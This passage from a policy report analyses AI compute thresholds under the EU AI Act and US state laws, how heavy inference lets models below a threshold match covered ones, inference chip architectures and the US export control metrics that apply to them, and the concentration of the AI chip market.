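| Later fine-tuning | Counted if the provider does it | Counted | Follows California |
| Duties below the threshold | Yes, if the Commission designates the model | No | No |

### A model just below the line

Take a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU figure. Suppose a user runs it with 100 times its normal inference, so that it works through 100,000 tokens on a question instead of 1,000. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference per order of training, the gain is

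2 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.43 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 27

3 × 10²⁴ × 27 ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If its performance does not plateau, the model performs like one trained with eight times the EU's threshold. It would need only 5.4 times its normal inference to match a model trained at that threshold, and about 135 times to match one trained at the American threshold. Its legal total stays at 3 × 10²⁴ throughout.

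The result depends heavily on the exchange rate. It is 3 × 10²⁶ operations if one order of magnitude of inference replaces one of training, and 3 × 10²⁵ if it takes two. Every result is above the EU's threshold, but only the one-for-one rate puts the model above the American one.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, comes close to this example. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper by Caparelli Piochi, points out that it took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a model below the threshold can match the leading models of its time, but weaker evidence that inference was the reason, because o1 also reasoned at length and OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train o1. DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently.

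### Adding inference to the total

Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the threshold but have regulators count the training compute that heavy inference replaces. They estimate that using two to three orders of magnitude more inference than is most efficient usually saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute. In mathematics and programming, five to six orders of inference save three to four of training. By the general estimate, the 100-fold inference in the example replaces between 1.33 and 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, for a converted total of 6.5 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator could place the model above the EU's threshold with some confidence but could not say whether it exceeds California's. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that such estimates come from experiments not designed for this purpose.

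The conversion also needs a normal amount of inference as its starting point, but a reasoning model has no fixed amount. The user often chooses how long it works, well after the developer has filed its estimate. A regulator could use the highest setting the provider offers, but that would not help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for as long as they like.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest similar adjustments for other techniques. For a model that builds on an existing one, for instance through distillation, the law could multiply the training compute by up to ten. The model in the example would then reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without any extra inference. But companies also distil models just to make them cheap to run, and the adjustment would bring many of those models under the law.

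Regulators could instead count the computation a model actually uses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) lists inference compute, data and new algorithms among the inputs that governments should monitor. Cloud companies could count the computation used by customers who rent their chips, but not by developers that own their data centers.

A running total of training and inference compute mostly measures a model's popularity. Suppose the model in the example has 150 billion parameters, so that an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A chatbot that gives a billion such answers a day would push the total past 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks. An answer with 100 times the tokens takes 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the training run. If a thousand people each used the model this way on a dangerous project, the total would hardly change. The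 total would be more useful for finding a company that runs thousands of copies of a model at once.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, gives four objections to regulating by inference compute:

- Researchers know less about how capability grows with inference than with training, and the growth depends on the method, the model and the difficulty of the task.
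- Several people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of each other. More copies mean a better chance that one solves the task, but also that one finds a shortcut with disastrous side effects.
- It is unclear what counts as one run. An agent can store its results, and another agent can use them later without knowing how much computation went into them.
- An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what used to take a long search, so the line between inference and training disappears.

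AISI's later measurements partly resolve the objection about missing scaling data, but they also confirm how much the gain varies from task to task. Defining a run is harder, because under a rule for runs above a billion tokens, a user could stop at 900 million, save the notes and start again. A customer could evade a per-customer limit by opening a second account. Agents that learn are less of a problem under the AI Act, because the provider's later training counts toward the model's total compute anyway. A customer's training counts only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

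### Triggers that need no running count

Ord has raised the possibility of a lower threshold for models that developers have post-trained to reason. The developer knows whether it has done this, so nobody has to meter the model's use. But the threshold is hard to set. To catch every model that 100-fold inference could lift to the EU's threshold, it would have to be 10²⁵ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than four times the 10²³ FLOP at which a model counts as general-purpose. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that at least 324 models had passed 10²³ FLOP by May 2025. Allowing for only tenfold inference would put the threshold at 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more manageable but would miss models whose users are determined enough to run more inference than that. And because reasoning is now standard in leading models, the lower threshold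 would soon apply to nearly everyone.

Caparelli Piochi would keep the threshold and change what providers disclose and test. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for a single call to the model, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. For high-risk uses, they would also log the model's full reasoning and let auditors read it. Signed technical specifications and usage logs would let a regulator check the declared budget.

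Testing at the full budget is the most valuable of these reforms, because a test with a small budget can make a dangerous model look safe. Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls on one task, and a user can also sample the same question many times, so a realistic test would need a budget for the whole task rather than for one call. AISI found models that were still improving at 50 million tokens. The logs are also imperfect because, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

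These reforms would go into annexes to the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models in the systemic-risk class. Unless the annexes also covered models outside that class, the new tests would not apply to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the existing tests also exclude.

A capability trigger would solve this in principle, because it would apply however a model became dangerous. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Under the text of the AI Act, high-impact capabilities are also enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. But regulators cannot test every model at every budget, so they need some way to choose what to test. Caputo expects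 the 10²⁵ threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a clear cutoff. The Act's capability test is also relative to the leading models, so one well behind them does not qualify even if a long run makes it useful to a terrorist. The Commission might still designate such a model for its impact.

Revenue or spending on computing would be much easier to check. A law that applied to every AI developer with more than $500 million in revenue would cover heavy internal use of a model, however little training the model had taken. It would miss a small company with a strong open-weight model. California and New York already use the revenue figure in their laws, but they would have to separate it from the compute threshold to get this effect.

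Osogami would limit how many actions an agent takes in a row without a human. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take T before it has to stop or consult someone. Developers would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, how they count them and why shorter sequences are safe. The limit applies to an agent's effects on the outside world, such as commands to other software, so it would not restrict a model that thinks for a long time and then gives one person a dangerous answer. Osogami would count the actions of a team of agents together, but admits having no solution for agents that happen to work toward the same end without coordinating. Regulators face the same difficulty when they try to define a run.

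### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of training thresholds treat them as a filter rather than a measure of risk. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes them as a way to pick out models for closer scrutiny, to be updated as technology changes. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Because training above the threshold costs millions of dollars, the law doesn't affect universities and small companies. Inference compute has none of these advantages, because the amount depends on what users do after release and developers rarely publish it. Ansari wants rules for inference but would keep the training thresholds as a first screen.

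This is a good defense if something else catches what the filter misses. In the EU, a provider can argue to the Commission that a flagged model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that the filter missed. California and New York have no such second step, so the filter's omissions are more serious there. Besides inference, a general threshold can miss specialised models, which can take very little training compute. For example, researchers reversed the aim of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, and it found tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours. The Biden order had a separate threshold for biology because such models can take so little compute to train.

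A filter also has to let most models through, and the current filters will catch more and more of them. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. Its median projection, made that May, was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its slow scenario had 10 models by the first date and 61 by the second, and its fast scenario had 80 and 528. For the median, Epoch assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year and that the biggest cluster would cost $200 billion by 2030. Epoch included only notable models and counted all versions built on one training run as a single model, so DeepSeek-R1 and its base model appear once. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

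Models are crossing the EU's lower threshold sooner. Pistillo and Villalobos put the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at around 20 at the end of 2024. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

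Raising the threshold would cover fewer models, but it would also let more models below the threshold match covered ones by using more inference. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would no longer fall under the presumption. At the 1.4 rate, that model would need less than three times its normal inference to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

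## How inference chips differ and what export rules measure

Export controls can restrict inference as well as training, but their effect depends on which chip properties the government measures. The American rules have mostly measured arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. Inference speed often depends more on memory, and some companies now build processors specifically for inference.

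### How a model produces an answer

A language model consists of a stack of layers, each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part that processes every token separately. In most large models, the feed-forward parts hold most of the parameters.

Inference begins with prefill, the stage in which the model processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can load a layer's parameters from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. Because the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each number it loads, its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. The chip also stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache so that it does not have to process the prompt again.

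The model then generates its answer one token at a time, a stage that engineers call decode. It runs each token through all its layers to get the next. Because each token depends on the previous one, the chip has to load the parameters and the cache again for every token, and it does very little arithmetic with them. Decode speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers per second.

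Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte (8 bits), for a total of 70 GB. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but more and faster memory, with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. At full rated speed, a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes

arithmetic: 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁴ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.71 seconds

loading the parameters: 70 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 0.015 seconds

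For a single token of the answer, the arithmetic takes only 0.00007 seconds, but loading the parameters still takes 0.015. The chip can therefore produce at most

4,800 ÷ 70 ≈ 69 tokens per second

for one user, although its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed would still produce 69, while one with twice the memory bandwidth would produce 137.

Operators can work around this limit in several ways. They can serve many users together, so that the chip loads the parameters once and produces a token for each user. If the caches are small, the arithmetic takes as long as the loading at about 200 users. Serving users together raises a data center's total output, but each user still gets at most 69 tokens per second, so one agent working through a long task runs no faster. Speeding up that agent requires faster memory or one of three other methods.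 The operator can split the model across several chips, which load their shares at the same time. A small model can draft a few tokens for the large one to check in a single pass. The operator can also use a model that needs only part of its parameters for each token, which reduces the loading.

### GPUs, cloud companies' chips and SRAM designs

Nvidia's main AI products are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can run almost any kind of parallel program. They store the model in DRAM, a large memory outside the processor. The GPUs in AI data centers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips beside the processor. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of HBM. Its newer Rubin GPU has 288 GB with a bandwidth of 22,000 GB per second, according to 3DTested.

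Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium also use HBM. They devote most of their arithmetic hardware to large grids of multipliers, which suit the matrix calculations in AI models but sacrifice some of a GPU's flexibility. Both companies design the chips for their own data centers, where they can adapt the software and the links between chips to the hardware. Memory bandwidth limits tokens per second in the same way as on a GPU. Trainium2 has a bandwidth of about 2,900 GB per second, so it could produce at most 41 tokens per second in the example above.

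SRAM is memory on the processor itself. It is much faster than DRAM but typically needs six transistors for each bit, while DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor, so far less of it fits on a chip. Groq, an American startup whose technology Nvidia licensed in late 2025, built its language processing units (LPUs) around SRAM. Nvidia lists the Groq 3 LPU as having 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150,000 GB per second, 31 times that of an H200's memory.

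The Groq design also handles data differently. A GPU keeps recently used data in small stores called caches, and the time a calculation takes depends on whether the data are there. The Groq 3 has no caches, according to StorageReview. Its compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions, addresses the memory directly. The compiler also schedules all traffic between chips in advance, according to ServeTheHome, and each chip passes on data for the others. This makes the timing predictable, which helps when hundreds of chips have to work on the same token.

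A Groq system needs hundreds of chips because each one holds only 0.5 GB. The 70 GB model fits on one H200 but would take up 140 Groq 3 chips. A full rack of 256 chips has 128 GB of SRAM, less than the memory of a single H200. But Groq chips read their memory far faster than an H200 does. Even if the 140 chips worked one after another, loading 70 GB at 150,000 GB per second would take less than 0.0005 seconds. That allows about 2,100 tokens per second, ignoring communication time between chips.

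### Which chips can train

GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips can all train and run models. Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs. Amazon named Trainium for training but also uses it for inference.

A small SRAM chip is poorly suited to training, mainly because training takes much more memory than inference. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: the parameter itself, the correction to it, and several running values that determine the size of the next correction. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore need 1,120 GB, which would fit on eight H200s but would fill 2,240 Groq 3 chips, or almost nine racks. The intermediate results for the backward pass would need still more memory. Nvidia presents the Groq 3 only as an inference chip, but Cerebras, another American company, sells an SRAM-based processor for both training and inference. It has 44 GB of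 SRAM and is made from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that factories normally cut into many chips.

A rule on inference chips would be hard to write. A rule covering every chip that can run a model would cover practically all AI chips. One covering only chips unsuitable for training would apply to the Groq 3 and a few similar products, but leave out the GPUs and TPUs that do much of the world's inference. Exempting inference-only chips would also be a problem, because reinforcement learning and the generation of training data consist largely of inference. A laboratory could do that part of the work on exempt chips and use GPUs only to adjust the parameters.

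### Groq 3 and Vera Rubin

Nvidia sells the Groq 3 as a companion to its own GPUs. One rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs, and a second, the Groq 3 LPX, holds 256 Groq chips. ServeTheHome notes that the second rack is optional and that Nvidia prescribes no fixed ratio between the two. Customers who care more about fast answers can add more Groq racks.

The Rubin GPUs process the prompt and store the key-value cache. For each token of the answer, the GPUs compute attention and the Groq chips compute the feed-forward parts, according to daily.dev's summary of Nvidia's technical description. The work passes back and forth between them in every layer. This division suits the chips' memories. The cache grows with the length of the text and differs for each user, so it needs the GPUs' large memory, while the feed-forward parameters stay the same and benefit most from fast SRAM.

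Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the system was in full production. In a test by Artificial Analysis, it produced 3,400 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on texts of 100,000 tokens. The bandwidth calculation gives a rough check on that figure. One Rubin GPU could produce at most 710 tokens per second if each of the model's 31 billion parameters takes up one byte and every token needs all of them. Memory as fast as a Groq 3 chip's SRAM would allow up to about 4,800, so the result is plausible. Several GPUs sharing the work could also exceed 710. Nvidia's comparison, "4x faster than the nearest alternative platform", is for this one model.

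Nvidia's larger claim, up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for models with a trillion parameters, is a projection. A trillion one-byte parameters would need 1,000 GB, which would fill the SRAM of about eight Groq LPX racks, although the GPUs could hold some of the parameters. Each rack also has 12 TB of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM that servers use, but it is far slower than SRAM.

### What the export rules measure

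The American rules express a chip's arithmetic speed as its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. That counts as two ordinary operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed that manufacturers advertise. With 8-bit numbers, the H200's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers, the chip runs at half the speed, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. Since October 2023, exporting a data center chip to China has required a license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance per unit of area is high enough.

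TPP doesn't include memory, which makes it a weak measure for inference. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, about a seventh of the H200's, but gave it a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second. In the example above, it could produce 57 tokens per second for one user, compared with 69 for the H200. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts* (2026) puts Nvidia's charge for the resulting losses at $5.5 billion.

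*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, includes a memory bandwidth limit. The Bureau, which administers the export controls within the Commerce Department, had normally refused licenses to send advanced AI chips to China. Under the rule, it considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is close to both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second.

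This easier treatment covers only exports from the United States to China and Macau. Shipments from other countries still face the presumption of denial. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment to confirm the chip's specifications. The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. Other conditions limit export volume and require the buyer to screen remote users.

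The table applies the two technical tests to an H200, to a B200 from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, and to a Groq 3. The Groq 3 entries use 3DTested's figure of 1.23 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which agrees with the total of 315 × 10¹⁵ for a rack of 256 chips.

| | H200 | B200 | Groq 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.23 × 10¹⁵ |
| TPP | 15,832 | 36,000 | 9,840 |
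| Below 21,000? | Yes | No | Yes |
| DRAM bandwidth (GB per second) | 4,800 | 8,000 | No HBM; small at most |
| Below 6,500? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bandwidth of main working memory (GB per second) | 4,800 | 8,000 | 150,000 |
| Review for China | Case by case | Presumption of denial | Case by case, if it meets the other conditions |

The result for the Groq 3 is a calculation from published specifications, not a decision by the Bureau. It follows from the definition of total DRAM bandwidth, which covers data moving between the processor and DRAM chips, including HBM and the GDDR memory of graphics cards, but does not cover SRAM. A manufacturer cannot keep DRAM out of the total by connecting it in an unusual way, because any DRAM traffic that does not count as interconnect bandwidth counts as DRAM bandwidth. The DDR5 in the Groq rack does not change the result, because a standard module delivers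 about 45 GB per second and a single chip would need more than 140 of them to reach the limit.

The DRAM test therefore misses a chip that gets its speed from SRAM. The Groq 3's SRAM bandwidth, which the test leaves out, is 23 times the limit and almost 19 times the bandwidth of the B200, which fails the test. The Groq 3 still needs a license, which the Bureau can refuse, because its TPP is twice the level that requires one. A buyer would also need many chips to benefit. Holding a 70 GB model takes 140, which together have as much TPP as 87 H200s, so they would still count heavily toward any limit on total TPP.

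The Groq 3 may also be too new for the rule to cover. According to its summary, the rule covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the Bureau published it, and Nvidia announced the Groq 3 two months later. However, the amended regulation contains no such date. It requires the applicant to report how many units it has shipped to American customers.

Adding SRAM bandwidth to the limit would catch many chips that depend on HBM for inference, because GPUs also contain fast SRAM, including a 50 MB cache on the H100. To avoid this, the government could count SRAM bandwidth only if the SRAM is large enough to serve as the main store for a model. It could also test how fast a group of chips runs a standard model, but the result would depend on the software and the size of the group.

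### The Groq chip for China

In March 2026, the week Nvidia presented the Groq 3 at its developer conference, Reuters reported, citing two sources, that the company was preparing a version of Groq's chips for China. One source said that the chips were not downgraded or made specifically for China, that they could be adapted to work with other systems, and that Nvidia expected to have them available in May. Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the story "totally false".

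A second report came in August. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* describes an article in The Information, a technology news outlet, in which two Nvidia employees said the company planned to ship small batches by the end of 2026 and already had several Chinese orders. The silicon was unchanged because it already complied with American export rules. Nvidia cannot sell Vera Rubin in China, so it had reportedly rewritten the software that divides work between the GPU and the LPU so the Groq chip could run alongside processors available there.

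Nvidia again denied the report, saying it had no LPU sales in China "today" and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap". Tom's Hardware notes that this denial was narrower than Huang's. It would not rule out later sales of the standard chip, which both reports described. The calculation above fits The Information's account in one respect, since an unmodified Groq 3 is within both technical limits. The chip would still need a license, and there is no public evidence that Nvidia has applied for one or shipped any of the chips.

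Chinese approval was also uncertain. China's government had blocked purchases of the H20 in 2025, and it told companies only shortly before the August report that it would allow some H200 imports. Those H200s would pair well with Groq chips, with the GPUs processing prompts and handling attention. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*).

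### Chips without HBM

Restricting HBM is one way governments can limit the supply of AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make almost all of it. In December 2024 the American government added HBM to its export controls, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, so that Chinese companies could not buy the memory and attach it to their own processors. A Groq 3 chip needs neither HBM nor the advanced packaging that goes with it. It also does not depend on TSMC, because Samsung makes it with a 4-nanometer process. 3DTested reports that Samsung raised production from about 9,000 wafers to about 15,000 as it moved from samples to commercial output.

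A shortage of HBM or of TSMC's capacity would therefore not directly limit the number of Groq chips. It could still limit Nvidia's combined system, whose Rubin GPUs use HBM. An SRAM design also needs a much larger quantity of advanced silicon for the same amount of memory. Matching the 141 GB of one H200 takes 282 Groq 3 chips. A Chinese designer who cannot get HBM could use SRAM instead, but would then need a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) that can produce advanced processors in very large numbers. This makes control over foundries more important.

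Because of Samsung's role, controls aimed at TSMC alone would not be enough. The American government can also regulate Samsung, because its rules extend to advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Recognizing a restricted chip is harder, since the customer who supplies the design may lie to the foundry about the chip's performance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains how the older guidance fell short. Under that guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. But chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and a customer could have a separate company package several harmless-looking pieces into one powerful product. Contracts could forbid the foundry to examine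 the design, and the foundry might be unable to judge performance from it anyway. A large SRAM chip would not have met the guidance's criteria, because it has no HBM.

The Bureau's answer in January 2025 was a presumption based on things that the manufacturers can check. If a foundry makes a logic chip with a 16/14-nanometer process or a more advanced one, the rules treat it as a restricted AI chip, and the foundry needs a license to ship it anywhere in the world. This applies to SRAM designs as much as to any other. The manufacturer could overcome the presumption in three ways:

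- The American government had approved or authorized the chip's designer.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself and verified that it was below the transistor limit, normally 30 billion.
- A packaging company on an American list verified the same thing.

The last two routes mainly helped small designers that were not approved themselves. Chinese companies could also exploit them by setting up a subsidiary in Southeast Asia and ordering chips just below the transistor limit.

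The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mostly concerns data centers abroad, but it also removes routes past the presumption for designers in countries that need a license for AI chips. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports that both transistor-count routes are now closed to designers based in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as well as to designers whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those countries. The American government now has to approve or authorize such a designer, or the manufacturer needs a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the change to November 19, 2026.

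The Korean article predicts that the change will hurt local industry. Six of the 24 packaging companies on the American list are South Korean, including Samsung, and their verification no longer helps these customers. Samsung's work on the Groq 3 is different because the designer, Nvidia, is American. But a Chinese-owned company that wanted Samsung to make a similar SRAM chip could no longer rely on a low transistor count, even if it ordered through Singapore.

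The presumption works only if foundries outside China apply it. It does little to restrict processors made in China's own foundries, whose output the United States tries to limit through controls on chipmaking equipment. Huawei, Baidu and Cambricon have introduced inference chips, so Chinese buyers would have other options even if no Groq chip reached them.

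## Who designs, owns and uses the hardware

Most public figures on who controls AI hardware come from Epoch AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* database, last updated on November 24, 2026, estimates how many chips the main designers have sold. Related databases estimate who owns and uses the chips. By the end of 2025, the designers had sold chips with a combined rated speed equal to that of about 20 million H100s.

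### How the estimates are made

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sells by dividing the company's quarterly AI hardware revenue among chip models, based on Nvidia's comments to investors, and then dividing each model's revenue by an estimated price. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, $23.3 billion in sales of the B300, a Blackwell chip, at $43,000 each comes to 541,000 chips. Each has the rated speed of about 2.5 H100s, so they count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

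Other companies disclose less. Google doesn't publish TPU sales, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides that by a chip price calculated from component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts, who disagree. The 2025 counts that You, Somala and Edelman (2025) collected in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* range from 200,000 Ascend chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. They chose a figure near the top of that range, equivalent to about 530,000 H100s, because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail.

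Most of the 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI has also made large revisions, raising its estimate of the TPUs' computing power by 36% in January 2026 and cutting its count of Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March, after Amazon disclosed volumes. The Trainium2 cut alone removed about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 4% of the world total. A difference of a few percentage points between two companies or two quarters therefore means little.

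### Design

Nvidia designed about 65% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, or over 13 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. Google designed 18%. The same data exaggerate the fall in Nvidia's share since early 2022, when they put it at 100%, because the figures for Google begin in late 2022 and those for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024.

In the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's quarterly table, Nvidia's share of newly sold computing power drops from 84% in the last quarter of 2023 to 62% in the next quarter, mostly because the three other companies enter the data then. With only Nvidia and Google counted, it drops from 84% to 82%. Nvidia's share then stayed between 61% and 65% through the third quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts it at 65.5% for the last quarter. Nvidia's cumulative share kept falling over those two years because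 new sales soon outweighed the older stock, and Nvidia had less than two thirds of the new sales but a larger share of the older stock.

US senators have put Nvidia's share of the GPU market at about 90%. This is compatible with a 65% share of all AI chips, because TPUs, Trainium chips and Huawei's processors are AI chips but not GPUs. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents and AMD sold 226,000. If those two companies make up the whole GPU market, Nvidia's share is 93%.

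Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Dividing the 17% that Nvidia and Google leave equally among Amazon, AMD and Huawei gives

65² + 18² + 3 × 5.67² ≈ 4,650

How the 17% is divided hardly matters, since the result would be only about 4,840 even if one company had all of it. The 2023 merger guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800. The 2010 guidelines set it at 2,500, which chip design also exceeds by a wide margin.

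Under the 2023 guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points. When two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their market shares. If Nvidia had 65% of a market and bought a rival with 1%, the index would rise by 2 × 65 × 1 = 130 points, enough to trigger the presumption.

But the 4,650 figure is based on the stock of chips, whereas competition law defines a market by the products a buyer could switch to if a seller raised its price. An A100 sold in 2022 does not restrain Nvidia's prices today, so current sales are a better basis. For the last quarter of 2025, they give an index of about 4,800. The choice of products affects the index much more. Until recently, Google kept its TPUs for its own data centers and cloud customers, so a company that wanted to buy chips could not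 choose them. If the market includes only Nvidia and AMD, the index is about 8,700. A court could also define a market for inference chips, or exclude China because of the export rules, and either choice would change the shares.

### In-house chips and their suppliers

Google's TPUs are the largest challenge to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are faster, the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total sales kept to that trend, TPUs made up about 14% of new computing power in the second quarter and 22% in the third. Their share was also 22% in the last quarter of 2025, so the doubling may have been a recovery rather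 than a lasting gain.

Google now sells TPUs as well as renting them out. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic has committed to over a million TPUs and is buying about 400,000 of them outright. OpenAI and Meta have their own chips in development or early production. Shipments of both are increasing, according to Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, quoted in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Broadcom expects to supply OpenAI with more than 5 gigawatts of custom chips in its 2028 financial year, according to Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*, compared with OpenAI's entire computing capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Broadcom's figure is a forecast to investors, and OpenAI could still reduce its plans.

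Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all depend on Broadcom for these chips. Broadcom expects its AI revenue, including networking chips, to reach about $115 billion in 2027 and to double again in 2028 (Fierce Network, *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*). More companies now have their own designs, but Broadcom does much of the engineering that turns them into chips. Amazon is an exception because it owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and also works with the design firms Marvell and Alchip.

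Manufacturing is even less diverse. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a database of the parts that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD use. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the database covers the most advanced processor wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes the wafers and does the packaging. Huawei also depended on TSMC for the processor dies in its Ascend chips until the United States tightened its export controls. Samsung's production of the Groq 3 is an alternative to TSMC, but still a small one.

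### Ownership

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of these to TPUs, with a 90% range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world total.

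Ownership figures are less certain than sales figures because Nvidia does not publish what each customer buys. Epoch AI estimates ownership from Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. The analyst firm Omdia estimated that the five hyperscalers bought about 1.2 million Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) in 2024, of which Microsoft bought 485,000. The hyperscalers' total is about 45% of the 2.7 million in Epoch AI's sales data, which is close to the roughly 50% share that Nvidia has reported for its largest customers.

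In-house chips help explain why ownership became more concentrated. Hyperscalers buy a little over half of Nvidia's chips, but Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. When Google builds more TPUs, chip design becomes less dependent on Nvidia, and ownership shifts toward the hyperscalers. An independent cloud company can buy Nvidia GPUs but has not been able to buy Trainium chips.

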